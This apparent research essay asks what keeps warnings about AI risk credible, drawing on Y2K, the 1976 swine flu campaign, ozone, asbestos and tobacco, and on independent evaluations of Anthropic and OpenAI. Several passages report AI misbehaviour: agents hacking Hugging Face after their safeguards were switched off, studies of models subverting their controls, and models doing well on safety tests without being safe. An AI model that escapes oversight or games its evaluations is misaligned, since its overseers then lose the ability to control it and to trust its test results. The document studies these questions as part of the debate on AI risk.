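In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. The researchers varied how readily a computer advised them to salt. The experiment first appeared in LeClerc's thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), which gives results for 354 participants. The last column shows their average trust in the forecasts on a scale from 1 to 6.

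| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

People trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but the effect was modest. Although they trusted the advice most at the 40% threshold, they followed it least there, perhaps because it had failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

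Telling participants the chance of freezing worked better than reducing false alarms. Among those who got advice at the 20% threshold, people who also saw the probability followed the advice more and made better decisions. Their choices had an expected cost of $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice and $920 for the best possible choices. Reducing false alarms by raising the threshold to 30% made no statistically significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. But 60% of the alarms at that threshold were still false, so the experiment did not test the effect of a low false-alarm rate.

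*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar game in which probabilities also led to more precautions than flat recommendations did. Its explanation is that a recommendation sounds certain, so people blame it more when nothing happens. Someone who has heard "a 30% chance" expects nothing to happen most of the time.

But stating a probability can backfire when it is low. In another of LeClerc's experiments, salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, participants who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a predicted temperature. Similarly, an AI researcher who warns of a 10% chance of extinction may give people a reason to do nothing, even if that risk would justify enormous precautions.

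These results apply to AI only loosely. The students learned every night whether the advice had been right, and it always came from the same computer. People who hear about AI get warnings from many speakers about many dangers, and may wait years to learn whether those warnings were right. Jones offers no evidence that the public is becoming less afraid of AI, and fear was still widespread in the September 2026 polls.

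### Wrong, heeded or early

When a predicted harm has not happened, the warning may have been wrong, people may have prevented the harm by acting on the warning, or the predicted date may not have come yet.

The Year 2000 problem is the usual example of a warning that people heeded. Many programs stored a year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion on checking and repairs, and very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. Many people decided that the computer industry had invented the danger, because consultants and software companies had earned a lot from it.

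The Y2K bug did cause errors where nobody fixed it. In 2000, a computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Sceptics pointed out, with good reason, that countries such as Italy had done much less than the United States or Britain and had few serious failures. But some of those countries relied less on computers, and all of them benefited from software that American companies had already repaired. Most likely, the repairs prevented real trouble and some of the money spent on them was wasted.

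The US swine flu campaign of 1976 ended differently. In February doctors found a new influenza virus among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, one of whom had died. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and about 45 million people received the vaccine from October. Officials stopped the campaign in December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later research put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

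No epidemic came. The vaccine didn't prevent one, because the virus had stopped spreading months before anyone was vaccinated. The officials had still been right to take the virus seriously. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, found that experts had privately put the chance of an epidemic at between 2% and 20%, but the memo that proposed the campaign called it "a strong possibility". If the true chance was 10%, preparations for an epidemic would prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. Officials could have told the public this in advance, and could have made the vaccine but waited for more cases before using it.

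The two affairs were easier to judge than most AI warnings because each had a deadline, January 1 for one and the winter flu season for the other. Researchers could also compare repaired computers with unrepaired ones. A similar comparison may be possible for Anthropic's warning about Mythos. If Anthropic's partners fix their software and attackers do little damage, critics may say that the company exaggerated. Researchers could then check whether attackers did more damage to software that nobody had examined with Mythos. They could not make such a comparison for OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, and they will never be able to make one for a warning of human extinction.

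### What a quiet year proves

A prediction that AI will write 90% of code within six months can be checked when the six months are over, while a statement that AI could one day destroy humanity can never be proved wrong because it has no deadline. Hubinger's warning is between the two in how testable it is, because it covers a set period, the next decade, but gives only a probability.

Suppose that the chance is exactly 10% over ten years and that the risk is the same every year. If p is the annual risk, the chance of surviving all ten years is

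(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.9

which makes p about 1.05%. Even if Hubinger is right, then, there is a 99% chance that any given year will pass without extinction.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right and that there is no risk at all. The listener should lower the chance that Hubinger is right from 50% to 49.7% after one quiet year, and only to 47% after ten. A prediction of a 50% risk over the decade would be easier to test, but ten quiet years would still lower the listener's confidence in it only to 33%.

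The risk may not be constant either. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considers current risks low. If the risk doubled every year and still came to 10% over the decade, it would be about 0.01% in the first year and more than 5% in the last. A 2027 without catastrophe would then be almost no evidence against his estimate.

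This makes the warning hard to refute, which protects it but also weakens it, because someone who chose 10% at random could repeat it every year. Also, if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone looking back will find that every such prediction has failed. Ball is therefore right to ask how Hubinger arrived at his number, because waiting will not show whether it is correct. Listeners need to examine the reasoning, or look at predictions by the same people that can be checked sooner.

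### Who expected too much and who expected too little

Predictions about what AI can do are much easier to check, and critics can point to plenty of failures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed, including Hinton's about radiologists, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz, who shares many of Amodei's worries about AI, called Amodei's forecast "not a good prediction" in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025).

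But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", so it probably shows more exaggeration than a fair sample would. Its verdicts on vague predictions also depend on interpretation. For example, it marks Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed, whereas *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) rates its authors' own similar forecast, that AI would "function more like employees" that year, as fairly accurate.

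In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider range of forecasters in October 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Jones. Over the previous 18 months, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better but were still too cautious, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

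| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |

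The researchers' prediction about mathematics was about 28 years too late. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, a prediction that was less than a year too early. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

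Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to find that progress was fast. He does report his own errors, including giving AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Other scores are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most tests, including FrontierMath. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated AI by 20 percentage points. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters expected a score of 88% on one programming test, but the best model scored 81%.

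Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. This partly supports Jones, since executives have warned of larger effects on jobs than have occurred so far. But Todd's figures contradict his wider claim that the industry's predictions never come true. Someone who ignored executives because of their record and trusted the typical AI researcher instead would have been much more wrong about mathematics.

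### Capability and catastrophe

A forecaster who has been right about AI's capabilities may still be wrong about catastrophe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. The listener's overall estimate of the risk is 10%. If the listener becomes certain that AI will be that powerful, the estimate doubles to 20%, but only because the first probability has risen. The second stays at 20%, because test scores in mathematics, for example, are not evidence of whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe.

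Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 with two endings, one of which has AI killing almost everyone. In July 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 75% of the scenario's pace. Revenue grew faster than the scenario projected. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. These results are a good reason to take Lifland and Kokotajlo's forecasts of AI progress seriously, but they provide almost no evidence about which ending is more likely.

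Incidents in which AI escapes control are more relevant, but people disagree about what they show. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, many people saw a machine that had defied its makers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, blames OpenAI, which had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She is probably right about the cause, but a company that makes such mistakes with today's systems could also make them with more powerful ones.

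In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but objects that nobody has convincingly explained how they would kill every human, even if they wanted to. He was wrong to dismiss Schmidt's forecast about mathematics, but this objection does not depend on AI being bad at mathematics.

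## Practices that kept warnings credible, and how AI compares

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Their paper gave the kind of explanation Marcus finds missing from warnings about AI. Manufacturers fought the idea for more than a decade. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production, which they later agreed to end.

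Histories of this and similar cases suggest that five practices help a warning stay credible. The speaker explains how the harm would happen and names something to measure, lets people who don't sell the product assess the claim, visibly gives something up, states uncertainty and corrects mistakes in public, and proposes a remedy that doesn't favour the speaker.

### A mechanism and something to measure

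CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere over many years, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Two reactions would follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a single oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone. One chlorine atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way, which explained how gas from spray cans could affect the whole planet.

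Other scientists could check each step. James Lovelock had already found a CFC in air samples taken across the Atlantic. In 1975 researchers used balloons to show that CFCs reached the stratosphere and became scarcer with height roughly as predicted, and in 1976 James Anderson detected chlorine monoxide there.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the cause was reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds, which Molina and Rowland had not considered. A year later NASA flew an aircraft from Chile into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Molina and Rowland had underestimated the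 danger, but because they had named the chemical responsible, scientists knew what to look for.

Some AI warnings also contain claims that people can check, such as Anthropic's claims about Mythos and software flaws. Another example is Amodei's claim that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

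Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Employees who answered informal polls had a much stronger impression of speed. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

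However, METR measured only the pace of progress, and nobody has an accepted test for whether AI will escape control. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this criticism in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). The essay calls companies' claims about the risk of losing control "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. A good score on a safety test may mean only that the model learned to do well on the test.

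The AI warnings lack an equivalent of chlorine monoxide, something that should increase before people lose control and that outsiders can measure. Researchers are looking for one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions can be answered, but Apollo needs OpenAI's cooperation to do so.

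### Assessors who do not sell the product

The companies that made and used CFCs disputed Molina and Rowland's theory. In 1975 the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer, reportedly called it "a science fiction tale". The industry also sponsored an American speaking tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the danger. Policymakers could instead consult the US National Academy of Sciences, which reviewed the evidence in 1976 and broadly supported the theory. By 1985 about 150 scientists from 11 countries were contributing to an international assessment organized by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others.

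The Montreal Protocol made such reviews permanent. It requires governments to reassess their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. Separate panels now cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. The technology panel has always included engineers from industry because they know which substitutes work, but these engineers do not determine how much ozone has been lost. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and again in 1992 after receiving new assessments.

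The British academies and Swiss Re provided outside assessments of nanotechnology in 2004. Outside assessment of AI is harder because the companies hold much of the evidence. Anyone with the right instruments could sample the stratosphere without DuPont's permission, but METR needed Anthropic's permission to study its unreleased models.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in the company's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

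METR is funded by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or the employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing from these companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) still answers "No." METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties from an audit, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

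Those are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published findings that the company could hardly have wanted. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much its work was accelerating. Anthropic wrote in that report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company called it plausible in the private version that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

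METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report gave the public the less dramatic account, which counts against the view that AI companies always exaggerate what AI can do. A company may have different incentives in a formal risk report than in an essay about the future, because admitting that a threshold has been crossed can oblige it to act.

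Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removal made the work harder to check. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable.

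Earlier in the year, METR had studied the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could state that, apart from the cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The November study was based on deeper access, but readers had to take more of it on trust.

METR did have the right to say when Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, so readers at least know which conclusions they are accepting on METR's word. Otherwise, they would have to suspect that Anthropic had removed the most damaging parts of any reassuring report. Cotra wants evaluators to publish much more of their evidence, partly so that other scientists can distinguish competent evaluators from those that are just friendly to the company.

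#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works on an agreed set of questions and can publish its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

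The assignments are short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Apollo is sending six people for four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, but praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

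Within three weeks Apollo complained publicly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, a report finding no sign of subversion would not reassure anyone who knew how little Apollo had seen. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

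Assessors can also have something to sell. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, Transluce has a tool for analysing what AI agents do, and Goodfire, a start-up, sells ways of looking inside models. All three could benefit if companies worry more about misbehaving AI. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially, yet one of them is Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

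#### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest counterpart to the ozone panels is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries nominated advisers. It found that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way, though some showed early signs of the abilities needed to do so. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was.

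Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a sceptic might question his role as chair. But the report has many authors with different views, recommends no policies, and gives references readers can follow. Its weakness is that its authors rely mostly on what companies and academics have published. They finished it two months before Anthropic announced Mythos and five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. No treaty obliges governments to respond to the report, and the United States, which had backed the first edition, did not endorse the second.

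### A cost the audience can see

Costly-signal theory suggests that a warning is more convincing if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere speaker would not make. Rowland later recalled that he received very few invitations to speak at chemistry departments for about ten years. The biologists who paused their own experiments before Asilomar made a more public sacrifice. In both cases other scientists could see what they were giving up, though most of the public probably couldn't.

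In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. DuPont gave up nothing at the time, but others could later hold the company to its promise. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to do so. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March because he did not think the evidence called for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop production.

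AI companies' safety thresholds are promises of this kind. A developer says in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as DuPont left itself room to decide what counted as reputable evidence. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is therefore important, even though both thought the immediate risk was low.

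Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing down reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) to improve safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much either company lost by doing this. The check on computing power that Anthropic dropped would have given METR some evidence about how much the company spends on safety.

#### Warnings from employees

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers wanted governments to be able to slow down the work that pays their salaries, and many presumably own shares in their employers. But they risked little by signing unless a government acted on the request, and a company cannot easily punish 1,100 people at once. The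 letter is better evidence of how widespread the worry is among people who know the systems than of what any one signer would sacrifice.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people outside OpenAI.

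Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's safety committees and said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Five weeks after the letter, OpenAI named METR one of its embedded assessors.

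If the researchers are right, they lost their jobs for putting safety first, which makes their warnings more credible. OpenAI says they broke rules, which a company could reasonably enforce, but it has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide who is right. In either case, if employees now think they could lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator, their silence is weaker evidence that OpenAI's systems are safe.

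METR also takes a risk when it criticizes a company. It acknowledged that its willingness to object to Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. If a government guaranteed evaluators access, it would remove that risk. Criticizing a company would then be less of a sacrifice, but evaluators would probably do it more often.

### Stated uncertainty and public correction

The US National Academy of Sciences kept changing its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at a steady rate:

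| Year of the academy's report | Expected eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept improving their measurements of reaction rates. Industry could point to the changes as proof that nobody understood the problem, and the lower estimates of the early 1980s did weaken the case for new rules. Yet when the ozone hole appeared, governments turned to the same community of scientists to explain it. Governments may have trusted these scientists because they had published estimates that weakened their own case. The history fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because governments might have had nobody else to ask.

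Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments in 2020, with 5,780 participants in total, on how stating uncertainty affects trust. Some participants read only a figure, such as a fall of 116,000 in UK unemployment. Others also read a range, from 17,000 to 215,000, or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. The topics included migration and climate change, and one experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their source only slightly less, and most of that decrease came from the verbal statements. This suggests that a speaker who is unsure will keep more trust by giving a range than by just saying the figure is uncertain.

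Disagreement between experts may damage a warning's credibility more than a stated margin of error does. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that people often reacted badly to disagreement, but seldom to ranges and error margins. METR reported both kinds of uncertainty about Anthropic. It said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate instead of twice, and that its own team did not fully agree. If people react to AI warnings in the same way, the range did little to hurt METR's credibility, while admitting the disagreement may have hurt it more. METR was still right to mention the disagreement, because readers could not examine the evidence themselves.

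Admitting mistakes can also improve scientists' reputations. In 2016, Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek asked people to judge scientists whose findings another laboratory had failed to reproduce. People rated those who accepted that they might have been wrong more favorably than those who attacked the new study. Anthropic has made at least one correction under outside pressure. METR (2026) found in May that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, kept its original review available and explained how the two reviews differed.

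#### What journalists do with caveats

A careful statement helps only if it survives the news. Petroc Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities, together with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories. Their 2014 study found that between a third and two-fifths of the releases exaggerated in each of three ways. The news usually followed:

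| Type of exaggeration | News stories that exaggerated if the press release did | News stories that exaggerated if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to people | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases were no more likely to get coverage. But Sumner and colleagues only observed what universities and journalists did, so the subject of the research might explain some of the pattern.

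Rachel Adams and colleagues followed this up with a randomized trial, published in 2019. They assigned some of 312 press releases from nine press offices to have claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, or both. News headlines matched the evidence for 56% of the releases assigned to have matching claims and 52% of the others. The difference was small partly because press officers did not always follow the assignment and had begun to write more cautiously anyway. When the researchers compared releases by what they actually contained, the figures were 60% and 32%. This second comparison is not randomized, so it is weaker evidence of cause.

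Caveats reached the news less often. About 20% of stories included one when the release did, and almost none did when the release had none. But adding caution did not measurably reduce coverage. Journalists covered 55% of the releases assigned to have matching claims and 55% of the rest.

Based on these studies, AI companies have little excuse for leaving the uncertainty out of a warning, though university press offices don't compete for investors as they do. A company that says "we think this is unlikely, but we tested it and could not rule it out" would probably still get news coverage, but most reporters may leave out "we think this is unlikely."

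### A remedy that does not favour the speaker

Rowland and Molina wanted governments to ban CFCs in spray cans, and they had no substitute to sell. The United States banned most of this use in 1978, which suited some companies. S. C. Johnson had announced in 1975 that it was giving up CFCs, and it used this in its advertising. Switching cost it little because other propellants were available and often cheaper.

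People still dispute why DuPont changed sides. It had looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s, largely stopped around 1980 when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. That September, the industry's main American lobby group accepted the case for international limits. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont expected to profit from a ban. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while the substitutes were more expensive and required research that few competitors could match. A treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind foreign rivals.

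Edward Parson, in his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, doubts that industry had substitutes ready and backed the treaty to sell them. Heckert's refusal in March 1988 also fits badly with that explanation, since a company planning to profit from a ban had no reason to resist one. The new evidence and the threat of lawsuits may have mattered as well. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, so the company could change its position without losing much revenue.

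The possible commercial motive was a good reason to examine the remedy separately from the chemistry. DuPont and others replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut hydrofluorocarbons too.

People's opinion of a solution can affect whether they believe in the problem. In a 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans agreed with a scientific statement about rising temperatures when the proposed solution relied on the free market, but only 22% did when it relied on government regulation. The experiment varied whether participants liked the solution, but did not test whether they cared that it would enrich the person proposing it.

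Remedies for AI risk vary in how much they help the people who propose them. Amodei's proposed speed limits could preserve a leading company's advantage. Gyges says that offering METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade real oversight, because Anthropic chose its own examiner. The employees are less open to this objection, since their letter requests tools that any government could use against any developer. Cotra asks companies to publish more of the evidence about their own risks, which would help both their competitors and their critics. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because it would benefit competitors.

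The *International AI Safety Report* avoids the problem by making no recommendations and leaving governments to decide what to do. The scientific panel for ozone does the same, but ozone also has a technology panel that tells governments which remedies would work, and AI has no equivalent.

### Sound warnings that people ignored

These practices do not ensure that anyone listens. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price told the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos workers they had examined had scarred lungs. They had a plausible mechanism, measurements and nothing to sell, and their remedy, controlling the dust, was modest. Britain introduced rules for some factories in 1931. In 1935 the president of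 an American asbestos company wrote privately that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999.

The case against cigarettes was just as careful. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 lung cancer patients in British hospitals with 709 other patients. Only two of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. Tobacco companies responded in 1954 with an advertisement in more than 400 American newspapers, in which they stressed how much remained unproven. In a Gallup poll that year, 41% of Americans thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer. The figure had risen to 71% by 1969, the year a tobacco executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Americans bought more cigarettes in 1981 than in any year before.

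The tobacco companies exploited the caution that makes scientists credible. The experiments on stated uncertainty did not include an opponent who spends millions of dollars repeating the caveats. Many people who accepted that smoking was dangerous also went on smoking, so belief does not automatically lead to action. DuPont could give up CFCs and remain a large chemical company, but a tobacco company could not give up cigarettes so easily. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to the tobacco companies, because advanced AI is nearly all they sell. Unlike the tobacco companies, they warn of the danger themselves, so the public does not have to see past their denials.

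A warning can also follow good practice and still be mistaken. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin after Canadian government scientists found bladder tumours in rats, and Congress required a warning label. The claim was specific, and the scientists did not sell sweeteners. These practices made the warning easier to test and correct. Later research showed that the tumours came from a process in rats that does not apply to people, and the label requirement ended in 2000.

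The ozone warning is famous because it succeeded, so it is a poor guide to why it succeeded. Suppose that 80 of 100 sound warnings name a mechanism, and that a quarter succeed whether or not they name one. Then 20 of the 25 successes name a mechanism, and so do 60 of the 75 failures. The share is 80% in both groups, so naming a mechanism made no difference, but someone who studied only the successes might think it did. To learn what makes warnings succeed, a historian would need a list of them chosen without regard to how they turned out, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

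Experiments avoid this problem, but they support some of the practices much better than others. Stating uncertainty in numbers has the most direct support, from van der Bles and colleagues, and the trial by Adams and colleagues found that press releases can be careful without losing coverage. Independence has partial support from the study in which doctors discounted drug trials that a company had paid for. The experiments with speakers who argued against their own interests, such as the criminal who wanted stronger law enforcement, are relevant to the practice of visibly giving something up, although those speakers gave up nothing.

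The evidence that naming a mechanism and something to measure helps keep warnings credible comes almost entirely from historical cases. Participants in the Engagious focus groups found an actual incident more convincing than executives' predictions, but the two differed in too many other ways for the comparison to count as a test. The evidence for proposing a remedy that doesn't benefit the speaker is also historical, because Campbell and Kay tested a different question. Researchers could test the remedy's effect directly by giving people the same AI warning with two remedies, one that would protect the speaker's company from competitors and one that would not.
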